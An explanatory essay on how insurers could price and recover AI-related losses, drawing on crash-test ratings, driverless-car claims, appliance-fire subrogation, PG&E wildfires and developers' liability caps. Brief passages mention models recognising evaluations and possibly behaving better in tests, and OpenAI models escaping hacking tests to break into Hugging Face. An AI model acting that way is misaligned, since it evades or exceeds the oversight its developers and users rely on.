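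The affiliate found early on that smaller cars had higher collision losses, although many people thought they were better at avoiding crashes. It later found that collision losses were 15% to 17% lower for cars with electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid. More manufacturers then began fitting it, and the federal government now requires it on new passenger vehicles.

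A car's claims also depend on who drives it. A sports car may have high losses because it attracts fast drivers, so the analysts adjust for factors other than the vehicle, as IIHS's *Insurance losses by make and model* explains. Insurers of AI will face the same problem, because a model popular with careless deployers would look more dangerous than it is.

#### Crash tests and how manufacturers responded

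Claims data on a car become available only after people have bought it and crashed it. In 1995 IIHS began publishing ratings from its own crash tests, starting with a 40 mph frontal crash in which 40% of the car's front hits the barrier. About half of the first vehicles tested earned one of the two lowest of four grades. Virtually all have earned the top grade, "good," since the 2013 model year. Buyers consulted the ratings, so manufacturers designed for the tests. According to IIHS, after it added a side test in 2003, manufacturers made curtain airbags standard and strengthened the pillars between the doors.

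Some manufacturers improved only the part of the car that the test hit. In 2012 IIHS added a frontal test in which only 25% of the car's width, on the driver's side, takes the impact. Four years later it tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reported that only one performed well enough for a good rating. Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* quotes the institute's explanation that the makers of two of the SUVs had probably used different or thicker material on the driver's side alone. IIHS introduced a passenger-side test in 2017, and nearly every vehicle it tests now does well on both sides.

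#### Did fewer people die?

Cars with better crash-test ratings protect their drivers better, but some ratings matter much more than others. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, in head-on crashes between similar vehicles, drivers of cars rated good in the original frontal test were 46% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. For the side test, the difference was 70% in crashes on the driver's side. For the narrower frontal test, it was only 12%, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, partly because that figure covers all kinds of frontal crashes. An insurer that gave the same discount for every good rating would have set some of those discounts badly wrong.

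The number of lives the program saved is harder to determine. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that it saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024, at a cost to insurers of $600 million. They compared death rates in vehicles with and without good ratings, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated vehicles had stayed at its starting level.

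This is the institute's estimate of its own work, and it is probably too high. It assumes that manufacturers would not have made these improvements without the ratings. Schumacher and colleagues limited the comparison to cars with certain safety features to separate the effect of their tests from that of federal rules, but mostly did not adjust for driver age or vehicle weight. More than half of the people they counted as saved weren't wearing seat belts. For this group, they divided deaths by all registered vehicles rather than by the number of people riding without a belt. Occupants of better-rated vehicles buckle up more often, so some of the apparent protection may come from seat belt use. Still, the program could have been well worth the money even if it saved only a small fraction of that number.

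More than 100 insurers support the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), and they write 94% of American private car liability premiums, according to the institute. As with fire inspections, no single insurer had much reason to pay for crash tests on its own. AI insurers could likewise share the cost of testing the leading AI models.

Crash ratings measure how well a car protects the people inside it, which gives buyers a personal reason to care about them. AI ratings might lack that advantage. IIHS researchers have also found that vehicles with tall, blunt fronts are more likely to kill the pedestrians they hit, but buyers have less personal reason to care about that. A rating of how often an AI agent harms its own user could attract customers, but a rating of harm to bystanders would need more help from liability or regulation.

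### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best example so far of insurers pricing what an AI system does. In 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re and the driverless taxi company Waymo published a study of liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars. Based on Swiss Re's records, the study estimated that human drivers would have had 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over that distance. Waymo had nine property damage claims (88% fewer) and two injury claims (92% fewer).

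Two claims are far too few to set a price. The long-run average for that many miles could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 7 injury claims. But even seven would be far below 26, so the study could show that a large discount was justified, but not exactly how large. An insurer can learn a lot from a few claims when it knows the exposure exactly and has a reliable human benchmark.

Waymo's later analyses cover many more driverless miles and also show far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. They count crashes rather than claims, so their results aren't directly comparable with Swiss Re's. Waymo took part in all of this research, which is a reason for some caution, but the gap is too wide for modest errors to explain.

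Some drivers can already get a discount for automated driving. In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade announced that it would cut its per-mile rate by about half for Tesla owners while Tesla's Full Self-Driving software was steering. A human still has to supervise that software, so the discount reflects the combined risk of the driver and the software. Drivers may also use it mainly on easy stretches of road, which would make it look safer than it would be elsewhere. The insurer could correct for this by comparing driving on similar roads, since the car records where and when the software was on.

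### What to count for language models and agents

A mile is a good unit of exposure because two cars that drive the same mile face roughly the same dangers. Language models have no obvious equivalent. An insurer could charge per conversation, but a conversation in which the model writes a birthday poem carries much less risk than one in which it controls a valve. Revenue is easy to check, but a free chatbot with millions of users has a lot of exposure and little revenue.

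For AI agents, a better unit of exposure might be the number of actions that could cost someone money, with each action weighted by the most it could cost. The heating system's agent would have a small exposure while it writes maintenance reports and a larger one while it controls water. These actions would be easy to count from logs, though a deployer could lower its bill by combining several small actions into one.

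An insurer with no loss data for a product usually uses data on similar risks. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016) includes the use of other data sources among the methods for pricing a new product. The underwriter can start with ordinary plumbing claims for the valves, or with professional negligence claims for an agent that prepares tax returns. But AI systems make some mistakes that people rarely make, so the underwriter would soon want evidence about the systems themselves.

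#### Incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents describe what can go wrong. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally classified 357 publicly reported incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026. She found that no standard precaution against hacking applied in 329 of them, and that such precautions would have helped only partly in the other 28. Identity checks and software patches don't prevent an authorized AI system from making a bad decision.

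Kenneally runs a company that aims to give underwriters evidence about AI risks, so she benefits if they find their usual questionnaires inadequate. Her conclusion is still plausible, and it would help an underwriter decide what to ask. A company's score on a cyber insurance questionnaire is probably a poor predictor of whether its chatbot will defame somebody.

Insurers can't calculate a price from the incidents because nobody knows how much AI use produced them. If the 357 incidents came from 100,000 business users, the risk per user would be 1,000 times higher than if they came from 100 million. Newspapers are also more likely to report strange or fatal cases than botched refunds. Kenneally found that harmful outputs were a small share of incidents but a much larger share of the worst ones, which could partly reflect what gets into the news.

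Lawsuit counts have a similar problem. CSIS cites data from the insurer Testudo showing that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. A cumulative count can only rise, and AI use grew enormously over the same period, so the figure doesn't show whether each use became riskier.

#### Developers' disclosures

Developers publish test results, known weaknesses and some incidents when they release a model. These disclosures can help an underwriter find hazards, but no insurer appears to have published evidence that they predict claims. They include only what a developer knows and chooses to publish, so a developer that looks hard for problems and reports them all may seem more dangerous than one that barely looks.

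An insurer can ask for information that the developer would not publish, and make cover conditional on its accuracy. This reduces selective reporting, but it can't reveal a problem the developer never found. Information about one model may also be wrong about the model that replaces it a few months later.

#### Evaluation scores and red-team failure rates

An evaluation measures how a model performs on a fixed set of tasks. Red-teamers try to make the model misbehave, and its failure rate is the share of attempts in which it does. Both resemble crash tests, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could compare its ratings with deaths in real crashes. No comparable study seems to exist for language models, so an underwriter doesn't know how much halving a model's red-team failure rate would reduce claims.

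Suppose testers find that two in every 1,000 attacks succeed against a chatbot that has 10 million conversations a year. If real attacks succeed at the same rate, the chatbot will fail about twice a year if one conversation in 10,000 contains an attack, and about 200 times if one in 100 does. The underwriter therefore has to estimate how common attacks are, how many failures harm someone, and how many of those people would win damages. Real attackers may also succeed more or less often than the testers did.

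Developers can tune a model to a familiar test, as some carmakers did when they strengthened only the driver's side for a crash test. They can also run twenty tests and report the best five. Both problems are smaller if an outside tester chooses the tests beforehand, keeps the questions secret and reports every result.

Test scores are harder to rely on when a model can recognize the test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model may behave differently in tests without anyone having programmed it to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from ordinary use far better than chance. This doesn't prove that they behave better in tests, but an insurer that relies on scores has to consider the possibility. Tests built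 from real work are harder for a model to recognize, and the insurer can also check whether failure rates in ordinary use match those in tests.

#### Logs of what agents do

Logs of an agent's actions are the closest equivalent to the driving records that car insurers use. An insurer can use them to count how often an agent tried something forbidden, how often a safeguard stopped it, and how often a person had to undo its work. Because the logs cover real use, a model gains less by behaving well only in tests. No public evidence yet shows that any of these counts predicts claims, but an insurer with logs from many customers could test whether they do.

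An insurer that uses logs carelessly can also discourage deployers from detecting errors. Suppose two deployers' agents each make 100 serious errors a year, but one deployer detects 80 and the other 20. If the insurer charges in proportion to detected errors, the more watchful deployer pays four times as much for the same danger. The insurer would do better to review a random sample of actions from both and reward good detection instead of a low error count.

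Model updates make earlier test results and logs a less reliable guide to future losses. A car's design stays much the same for years, so claims on last year's cars help to price this year's. An agent's record may cover three versions of the model in twelve months, and the deployer may have changed its instructions and permissions as well. The old record is still useful, but less so when an update gives the agent new powers. Running the same tests on both versions would help the insurer decide how much weight to give the old record.

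### Pricing from causes when claims are too few

An insurer can estimate the steps that lead to a loss instead of waiting for losses to occur. Property insurers already do this for catastrophes, often with models from specialist firms. In *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, Ge and Zhu (2023) apply the idea to an AI tool that diagnoses Covid-19. They estimate how often the tool gives a wrong diagnosis and what each error costs. For example, a healthy patient wrongly told to quarantine loses about 20% of normal productivity for each day of working from home. They then multiply by the number of patients and add an allowance for unforeseeable failures. This allowance shrinks as insurers learn more about the technology.

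This works fairly well for a diagnosis, which is right or wrong and which a developer can test on thousands of patients. An agent that runs a building has many more ways to fail. Still, the underwriter could divide the flood into parts. Suppose the model seriously misreads a sensor twice a year in each building, opens the valves after 5% of these misreadings, and does damage in 20% of those cases because nobody closes them in time. The yearly chance of a flood is then about

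2 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 2%.

Across 300 buildings, that means 600 misreadings, 30 valve openings and six floods a year. By the 90% standard above, one year of logs would give the misreading rate to within about 7%, but counting floods alone would give the flood rate only to within about 67%. The underwriter can also estimate how often a misreading opens a valve by replaying misreadings in a simulator, and how often an open valve causes a flood by running drills. If a shut-off works in half of the simulated openings, the underwriter has a reason to offer a discount without waiting for hundreds of floods.

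Errors in these estimates multiply, however. If each of the three numbers is really twice the estimate, the yearly chance is 16%. The steps may also be connected, for example if the model makes most of its mistakes at night, when nobody is around to close the valves. And a list of causes omits any its author didn't think of. An underwriter pricing OpenAI's hacking tests in early 2026 might well have left out the possibility that the models would escape and break into Hugging Face. Causal models are therefore more useful for familiar failures than for the rare disasters that worry insurers most.

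### A shared record of AI claims

CSIS proposes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology run a two-track database of AI incidents modeled on aviation's confidential reporting system. CSIS calls this the cheapest of its recommendations and argues that it would supply the missing data on how often losses happen and how large they are. Aviation's system is a good model for learning about hazards, because pilots report mistakes more freely when they needn't fear punishment. But NASA, which runs the system, warns that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, so it is a poor model for measuring frequency.

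The Highway Loss Data Institute is a better model for pricing, because insurers give it their claims together with the number of cars they cover. Suppose 100,000 businesses insured their AI systems and 1% had a claim each year. If their insurers pooled claims data, they would have 1,082 claims in about 13 months. An insurer with 2% of the market would need about 54 years to collect that many using only its own claims.

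The pool would need an equivalent of the vehicle identification number, which lets researchers match a crash to a car's make, model and rating. For each AI claim, insurers would have to record the model and version, what the deployer allowed it to do, which safeguards were running, and how much they paid. They would also have to report the same details, apart from the payment, for customers without claims. A deployer may not know which version it was using, so developers would have to supply that information.

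Insurers have little loss data to pool while they exclude AI losses or pay them under policies sold without any questions about AI. They could start by asking a few questions about AI when ordinary policies come up for renewal and marking any claim in which an AI system played a part. This would cost little, and even insurers planning to exclude AI would learn which losses they would be excluding.

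## Recovering losses from the maker of a faulty product

An insurer that has priced a hazard badly can still recover some of its money if someone else caused the loss. American home insurers routinely do this after house fires. They pay the owner, find out which appliance started the fire, and sue the company that made or sold it.

Three suits from early October 2026 are typical. A Wisconsin insurer is suing Amazon for $301,936 over a fire it blames on an Amazon Basics coffee maker's thermostat, according to *Insurer chases $302K from Amazon over coffee maker fire* (Romero, 2026). *$456K bathroom fan fire puts Broan-NuTone in insurer's crosshairs* (Romero, 2026) describes Liberty Insurance's claim over a fan whose thermal safeguard allegedly failed. Ohio Mutual is suing GE Appliances over a dryer that allegedly short-circuited within its five-year warranty (Romero, *Insurer alleges GE dryer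 sparked house fire while still under warranty*, 2026).

### From the fire to the settlement

For example, in its *Complaint* (2023), the insurer Bankers Standard alleges that a dehumidifier made by the Chinese company Gree failed and started a 2020 fire at the home of its policyholder, John Lupoli, in Glenville, North Carolina. Bankers Standard had paid Lupoli about $900,000 and taken over his claim through subrogation.

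An insurer that hopes to recover its money has to preserve the evidence before anyone clears the site. Cozen O'Connor, a law firm that brings these claims for insurers, advises them after a kitchen fire to collect everything that could have started it and to invite possible defendants to examine the scene and the remains (*Whirlpool Fined $11.5M for Failing to Notify of Faulty Cooktops*, 2023). If the insurer's engineer takes the appliance apart alone, the maker loses its chance to look for another cause, and a judge may exclude the engineer's evidence or dismiss the case.

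The engineers then have to find the cause and show that the appliance failed, not just that the fire began near it. The suits over the coffee maker and the fan both blame a part that should have cut off the heat. Proving that this part failed also counters the argument that the owner left the appliance running.

The maker can be hard to identify because the name on an appliance often isn't the manufacturer's, and a fire may have destroyed the label. Gree's dehumidifiers were sold under more than a dozen brand names. Cozen O'Connor's *1.56 Million Additional Gree Manufactured Dehumidifiers Recalled for Fire Hazards* explains that experts can usually recognize a Gree machine from its burnt remains, so insurers should rarely give up on recovering a loss because the owner can't name the model. The firm earns fees from such cases, but its advice seems sound.

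Bankers Standard sued Gree's parent company, its Hong Kong exporter and two American distributors in October 2023. It filed three weeks before the third anniversary of the fire, North Carolina's usual deadline for property damage claims.

Most such claims settle. Insurers that go to trial sometimes lose, even when they have an expert and the burnt appliance as evidence. A New Jersey jury cleared the appliance maker Electrolux over a dryer fire in 2013 (*Jury Clears Electrolux In Insurer's Dryer Defect Suit*, Rodriguez, 2013), and State Farm lost a case over an allegedly defective charger (*Jury Sides with Techtronic in State Farm Fire Lawsuit*, Exlitem, 2025). Cases can also take years. State Farm brought a dryer case against Electrolux in 2008, and a federal judge was still ruling on motions in 2013 (*State Farm Fire & Cas. v. Electrolux Home Prods*, Lee, 2013).

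### The rules an insurer inherits

An insurer suing through subrogation gets no better claim than its policyholder had. If Lupoli had ignored a recall notice, the defendants could use that against Bankers Standard as they could have against him. The deadline to sue normally runs from the date of the fire, even if the insurer took a year to pay. If a policyholder has already accepted $5,000 from the maker and signed away further claims, the insurer may have nothing to pursue, though courts often make an exception when the maker knew that an insurer was involved.

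Owners often lose more than their policy pays, so the insurer and the owner may compete for the money recovered from the maker. Under the made-whole rule, the owner recovers uninsured losses first. Suppose a fire does $400,000 of damage, the insurer pays its $300,000 limit, and the maker settles for $150,000. The table shows three ways to divide the settlement, ignoring legal costs.

| How they divide the $150,000 | Owner receives | Insurer receives |
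|---|---|---|
| Owner made whole first | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| In proportion to their losses | $37,500 | $112,500 |
| Insurer first | Nothing | $150,000 |

American states differ on which rule applies, and many let a clearly worded policy override the made-whole rule. The maker pays $150,000 in every row, so the division can affect its incentives only by changing whether anybody sues. If the insurer has to pay all $60,000 of the legal costs, it would lose $10,000 under the made-whole rule. So although that rule protects the owner, the maker may end up paying nothing unless the owner shares the legal costs or sues independently.

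An insurer also can't use subrogation against its own policyholder for a loss the policy covers. If Lupoli had started the fire by carelessly leaving a pan on the stove, Bankers Standard would have had to pay and couldn't have sued him to get the money back. Otherwise the insurer could shift back to him the risk he had paid it to take. Many states extend this protection to tenants, treating them as if the landlord's fire policy covered them too.

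An insurer may cover the house under one policy and the appliance maker's liability under another. It then has little reason to press the claim hard, even where the law allows it, because it would be paying some of the recovery to itself.

### Waivers in construction contracts

Parties to a contract can give up subrogation before anything goes wrong, and construction companies commonly do. Under the widely used standard terms of the American Institute of Architects, the owner and the contractors waive claims against one another for damage that property insurance covers. If a roofer's torch burns down a half-finished building, the property insurer pays for the rebuilding but can't sue the roofer, because the owner has already waived the claim.

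Builders waive subrogation because a dozen firms may be working on a site, and if each fire led to a lawsuit among them, they would stop cooperating and the project would stall. Buying one policy on the building is also cheaper than having every subcontractor buy enough liability insurance to replace it. Insurers generally accept these waivers if the parties agree to them before a loss.

The waiver removes one of the roofer's reasons to be careful. The property insurer has to replace that incentive, for example by requiring someone to watch for smoldering material after the torch work ends. The waiver doesn't protect outsiders to the contract, so the insurer can still sue the torch's manufacturer if the torch was defective. Courts disagree about whether the waiver covers damage to other property, such as an existing building next to the new one. Many hold that it covers anything the owner's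 policy pays for, while others limit it to the construction work.

### Did insurers get dangerous dehumidifiers off the market?

If subrogation makes products safer, insurers' claims should sometimes prompt a redesign or a recall. Gree is a good test of this because the Gree companies admitted a detailed history of the defect when they settled criminal charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) contains that history and is the main source for the early dates below.

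| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2012 | The chief executive of Gree USA sees a video of a burning dehumidifier, the third reported fire in about two months |
| September 2012 | Managers discuss two defects and decide to delay a recall |
| January 2013 | The American companies' own insurer suggests a recall |
| March 2013 | The companies first report the fires to the regulator |
| September 2013 | Gree recalls 2.2 million dehumidifiers |
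| March 2016 | Gree agrees to a $15.45 million civil penalty |
| 2017 | Fifteen insurers sue together, and settle in 2018 |
| October 2021 | The companies settle the criminal case |
| October 2023 | Bankers Standard sues over Lupoli's fire |

The known suits all came after the recall. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that the 15 insurers settled their suit for an undisclosed sum. Insurers usually send a demand before they sue, so some may have contacted Gree earlier. In September 2012 a Gree manager wrote that Gree USA would be the one to answer an unnamed "insurance company" and the regulator. This may point to an early claim, but nothing in the agreed history suggests that it prompted the recall.

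The January 2013 advice came from an insurer that covered the companies' own liability. A Gree USA officer passed on its suggestion that they report the defect and recall the machines. The insurer also asked whether anyone had tested the design, and the companies answered that several tests had found no fault. In fact, an outside laboratory had confirmed in November that the compressors could overheat. The companies sold more than 37,000 defective machines in January and February. The insurer was right, but it relied on the companies' own account of the tests and only suggested that they act.

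The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator, found that before the recall Gree had changed its design to fix the problem without reporting the changes. New buyers may have been safer, but owners of the old machines got no warning.

A large customer seems to have persuaded Gree much sooner. Bankers Standard alleges that in late 2010 General Electric, which sold Gree's machines under its own name, demanded safer plastics and other changes because of overheating and fires. Gree allegedly made the changes for General Electric from January 2011 but kept selling the old design under other brands. If so, the threat of losing one big customer led Gree to improve only that customer's products.

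The chief executive of Gree USA warned in July 2012 that the fires could lead to lawsuits and an expensive recall. In September he offered to report the defect if its Chinese parent company would pay all the future costs. A manager promised to compensate Gree USA, but nobody reported the defect that month. The promise may have reduced Gree USA's reason to act, much as an insurance policy with a flat premium would have.

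The money at stake helps explain the delay. From September 2012 to April 2013, Gree received at least $9.5 million for defective machines, while fires did at least $2.1 million of damage to property. Recovering that $2.1 million in full would have taken less than a quarter of the revenue from those sales. Managers who cared mostly about the next few months had little to fear from insurers, although Gree's profit would have been smaller than its revenue and the machines could burn houses for years afterwards.

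The government's penalties were much larger. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement of Further Information* (2022) puts the combined penalties and forfeiture at $91.2 million, nearly five times the roughly $19 million of reported property damage. Gree also agreed to pay restitution, including to the victims' insurers for claims they had paid. Two Gree USA executives were later sentenced to 38 and 40 months in prison, according to the department.

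These prosecutions helped the insurers more than the insurers seem to have helped the prosecutors. Much of the complaint over Lupoli's fire repeats what Gree had admitted to the government, so the insurer didn't have to discover for itself that managers had known about the defect.

A recall also leaves some dangerous products in use. According to Bankers Standard, owners had returned only 240,000 of the 2.5 million recalled machines by May 2015. Lupoli's house burned more than five years later. In 2023 Gree recalled another 1.56 million machines, which CPSC's *Gree Recalls 1.56 Million Dehumidifiers Due to Fire and Burn Hazards* linked to at least 23 fires. The CPSC has since warned that four deaths may be connected to recalled Gree machines.

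Other appliances show a similar order of events. The regulator fined Whirlpool for allegedly withholding more than 150 complaints from consumers about cooktops that turned themselves on. Insurance Business' *State Farm, Farmers Alliance sue Samsung over recalled electric range fire* reports that two insurers sued Samsung, alleging that it knew of more than 300 incidents before the fire whose damage they paid for. Samsung recalled the range nearly three months after that fire, and the insurers sued after the recall. Insurers may sometimes prompt recalls or redesigns without it being widely known, since a quiet settlement followed by a quiet redesign would leave little public record, but these cases give no reason to assume that this happens often.

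### Which fires are worth a lawsuit

The timing makes sense once one considers what a lawsuit costs. Suppose that investigating a fire costs $10,000, that suing costs another $50,000, and that the insurer has a 40% chance of winning once its investigator finds a defect. For a $300,000 fire, the suit is worth

0.40 × $300,000 − $50,000 = $70,000

on average. But the insurer has to pay for the investigation before it knows whether the appliance was defective. If that is true of only one such fire in ten, the chance to sue is worth $7,000, which doesn't cover the $10,000. A recall might raise the odds to one in two, and the chance to sue would then be worth $35,000. Insurers that only want their money back therefore have good reason to wait for somebody else to discover the defect.

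Insurers investigate many large fires anyway to rule out arson or to check that the policy applies, so the extra cost of examining an appliance can be small. But with the same odds, a suit over a $40,000 kitchen fire would cost $50,000 and recover $16,000 on average. If a defect causes only small fires, insurers could pay for thousands of them without seeking repayment from the maker.

Insurers can solve this problem by combining claims. Suppose one company has paid for 100 fires of $40,000 each and thinks the same defect caused them all. If it spends $500,000 on shared experts and lawyers and $5,000 on each fire, the case costs $1 million. A 40% chance of recovering $4 million is worth $1.6 million, so the suit is now worth bringing. But one bad verdict could defeat all 100 claims.

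State Farm sued Electrolux over $12 million of claims from dryer fires. Courthouse News' *Insurer Demands $12 Million From Electrolux* reports that State Farm alleged lint could collect behind the dryer's drum, close enough to the heater to ignite. An insurer with scores of similar fires could suspect the design, whereas a single owner might have blamed herself for not cleaning the dryer. Electrolux asked the court to split the claims and send them to local courts, but a federal judge refused in July 2012, according to Law360's *State Farm Fire and Casualty Company et al v. Electrolux Home Products*. Splitting the claims would have greatly increased the cost of experts for each fire.

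Insurers also gain experience from case to case. They know which engineers persuade juries, which makers settle and what a reasonable settlement looks like.

But even an insurer that spots a defect early mostly wants to be paid. Suppose it covers a tenth of the homes that contain a dangerous dryer. It would get the full benefit of a cash settlement but only about a tenth of the savings from a redesign, since the rest would go to competitors and uninsured owners. It therefore has little reason to accept less money in exchange for a safer dryer. The maker may also pay extra to keep the settlement confidential, which prevents other owners from learning about the danger.

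Insurers don't have to warn the regulator either, because federal law puts the duty to report on companies that make, import, distribute or sell a product. A home insurer could still report a dangerous product voluntarily, as anybody can, at little cost. Requiring insurers to report when they have several similar claims would be a cheap way to make their data useful before a recall.

### PG&E and the price of wildfires

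After a large wildfire, the cost of an investigation is trivial compared with what insurers have paid. Fires in Northern California in 2017 and 2018 destroyed more than 20,000 homes and killed 130 people, according to KQED. California law also makes claims against utilities easier than appliance claims, because courts can hold a utility liable for property damage from its power lines even if it wasn't negligent. An insurer mainly has to prove that the lines started the fire.

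PG&E, the utility that serves most of Northern California, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. Claims Journal (2019) reported that PG&E expected more than $30 billion in wildfire liabilities and that an earlier version of its reorganization plan capped payments to insurers at $8.5 billion. In September, PG&E agreed to pay $11 billion to a group holding about 85% of the insurers' claims, according to YubaNet (2019). Courthouse News calculated that this was 55% of the $20 billion the insurers had wanted, which is less than the 60% that would have justified the safeguard in the earlier example.

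The insurers did well compared with many homeowners. In December 2019 PG&E agreed to put $13.5 billion into a trust for individual victims, about half of it in its own shares, while the insurers took cash. When a defendant can't pay everyone in full, insurers compete for the money with people whose policies didn't cover all their losses.

Insurers' claims accounted for more than two-fifths of the $25.5 billion that PG&E agreed to pay for wildfire claims. Without subrogation, much of that cost would have stayed with the insurers and their customers. PG&E's shares had lost more than three-quarters of their value since shortly before the 2017 fires, so the threat of liability clearly hurt its owners.

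PG&E changed its practices considerably. In October 2019 it cut power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses during dangerous winds. In 2021 it began setting lines to switch off within a tenth of a second of touching a branch and announced a plan to bury 10,000 miles of line. It also trimmed more trees and installed more weather stations.

The insurers' claims were only one of the pressures that led PG&E to do more to prevent fires. They made fires much more expensive for the company, but it also pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the 2018 Camp Fire, and new state laws required utilities to submit detailed fire prevention plans. San Diego Gas & Electric had already begun shutting off power in high winds after fires in 2007. Nobody can separate the effects of these pressures.

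Some of the precautions also shifted losses and risks to other people. When a utility cuts the power, it avoids paying for a fire, but shops lose their stock and people who depend on medical equipment at home are at risk. A utility that owes billions for fires and little for blackouts will probably cut the power too often. Insurers have no reason to correct this unless they also pay for blackout losses.

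### California's attempt to limit insurers' suits

In August 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked lawmakers to limit insurers' right to recover wildfire losses from utilities. *Newsom makes last-minute push for California utilities to pay less for wildfires* (Kuang and Sumagaysay, 2026) describes the case for the change. Californians pay the second-highest electricity rates in the country, partly because of fire costs, and rates could rise further if lenders start to see the utilities as too risky. But the three big investor-owned utilities weren't in imminent danger, and their profits had risen the year before.

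Insurers ran advertisements against what they called a "utility bailout." They warned that the proposal could add 10% to 20% to homeowners' premiums statewide, according to *California drops subrogation curb, sparing homeowners another rate hit* (Rosanes, 2026). Insurers had an interest in a high figure, but premiums would have had to rise by some amount to replace the lost recoveries. *After weeks of pushback, Newsom drops his utility wildfire cost plan* (Kuang and Sumagaysay, 2026) reports that Newsom gave up most of the plan on August 29 after lawmakers, insurers and fire survivors objected.

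Much of the argument was about whether people should pay for fires through their electricity bills or their insurance premiums, though most households pay both. Safety depends more on how much of the cost falls on the utilities' shareholders, because they choose the managers who decide how many trees to trim. If regulators let a utility pass the whole cost to its customers, a successful suit by an insurer would do little to make the utility more careful.

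California divides the cost through a wildfire fund. *California Blocks Newsom's Push to Shift Wildfire Costs to Insurers* (Halvorsen, 2026), which is strongly critical of the governor's plan, puts the fund at $21 billion, half from shareholders and half from customers. The fund helps pay claims once a utility's insurance runs out. The utility must repay the fund, up to a cap, if regulators find that it managed its lines imprudently. Insurers' suits therefore put the most pressure on shareholders when regulators are willing to make that finding.

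Halvorsen reports that the compromise bill, SB 492, keeps insurers' right to sue but restricts the purchase of wildfire claims by hedge funds and private equity firms. Such investors had offered to buy insurers' claims against Southern California Edison after the Eaton Fire of January 2025. If an insurer sells a $100 million claim for $40 million, it gets cash early and the buyer takes the risk of losing the case. The utility still faces the same $100 million claim, often from an opponent that can afford to wait. If insurers can't sell, some may settle sooner for less, and utilities would then pay less for the fires they cause.

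## Recovering an insured AI loss from the developer

People rarely sign a contract with the company that made their dryer, so if the dryer starts a fire, their insurer can sue that company for the whole cost. A business that builds on an AI model has usually agreed to the developer's terms, which also bind the business's insurer. After the office-block flood, the property company's insurer paid $3 million and the bookshop's insurer paid $1 million. The developer can enforce its terms against the property company's insurer but not against the bookshop's, because the bookshop never agreed to them.

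No insurer is widely known to have sued an AI developer to recover a claim it had paid. Some insurers may have settled privately or gone to arbitration, which leave little public record. The closest court decisions concern data breaches at software suppliers.

### The terms a deployer's insurer inherits

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months." The cap applies to claims for negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract. The terms also rule out compensation for lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses, and provide the service "as is."

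The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement similarly caps liability at "the total amount customer paid to OpenAI" over twelve months, except for gross negligence and willful misconduct. For AI agents, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add, "You are responsible for actions they take."

Neither developer applies its cap to the indemnity it gives business customers against intellectual property claims. *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, by the law firm Honigman, describes a less generous typical contract, in which the cap covers indemnities too. But the developers' indemnity doesn't help the property company's insurer, because the flood claim doesn't involve intellectual property.

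New features often come with even less protection. OpenAI gives no indemnity and accepts no liability for beta services, which are the ones it has tested least. In April, Google Cloud (2026) listed the AI services covered by its additional indemnity. For its main developer platform, the list included only generally available versions of models such as Gemini.

Developers have a reasonable argument for capping their liability. A developer may not know whether a customer that pays $60,000 a year uses the model to write newsletters or to control sprinkler valves. The customer knows, and can add a mechanical shut-off to the valves. Honigman also points out that AI suppliers cap their liability partly because they can't insure it. Still, only the developer can fix the model itself.

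### A $2 million cap on a $50 million loss

Suppose the $50 million loss in the running example falls on one deployer that pays the developer $2 million a year. If the contract caps the developer's liability at 12 months of fees, the deployer's insurer can recover at most 4% of the loss, even if it proves its whole claim. The $300,000 safeguard is worth buying only if the developer expects to pay at least 60% of the loss. At 4%, the safeguard saves the developer an expected $20,000 a year. The deployer would have to spend $30 million a year on the model before the cap allowed a 60% recovery.

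The cap matters less when a loss is small compared with the fees. If the $50 million loss were spread evenly across 1,000 deployers, each losing $50,000 and paying $40,000 a year in fees, insurers could recover up to 80% under the caps. The main obstacle would then be the cost of pursuing 1,000 claims.

An insurer can try to avoid the cap by proving gross negligence, which usually means an extreme lack of care. California law, which governs both developers' contracts with most American customers, also limits how far a contract can excuse serious misconduct. In 2025 the state's supreme court held that a contract can't cap damages for willful injury. But most software failures are ordinary mistakes. The insurer may recover less than the cap, because the developer could argue that water damage is an indirect result of a bad output and that the contract excludes it.

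### What a bystander's insurer can claim

The cap doesn't apply to the bookshop's insurer, but the insurer has to sue in tort, the part of the law that covers wrongs between people without a contract. The shop's books are physically ruined, so the insurer can sue for negligence or a defective product if it can prove what went wrong.

The insurer of a café across the street would have a weaker claim. If the flood closed the street for a week and the café lost $40,000 of sales, its insurer would probably recover nothing from the developer. American courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial harm, under a rule known as the economic loss doctrine. One careless act can cost thousands of strangers money, and judges don't want to make the careless party pay all of them. They also don't want negligence law to override the terms that businesses have agreed with one another.

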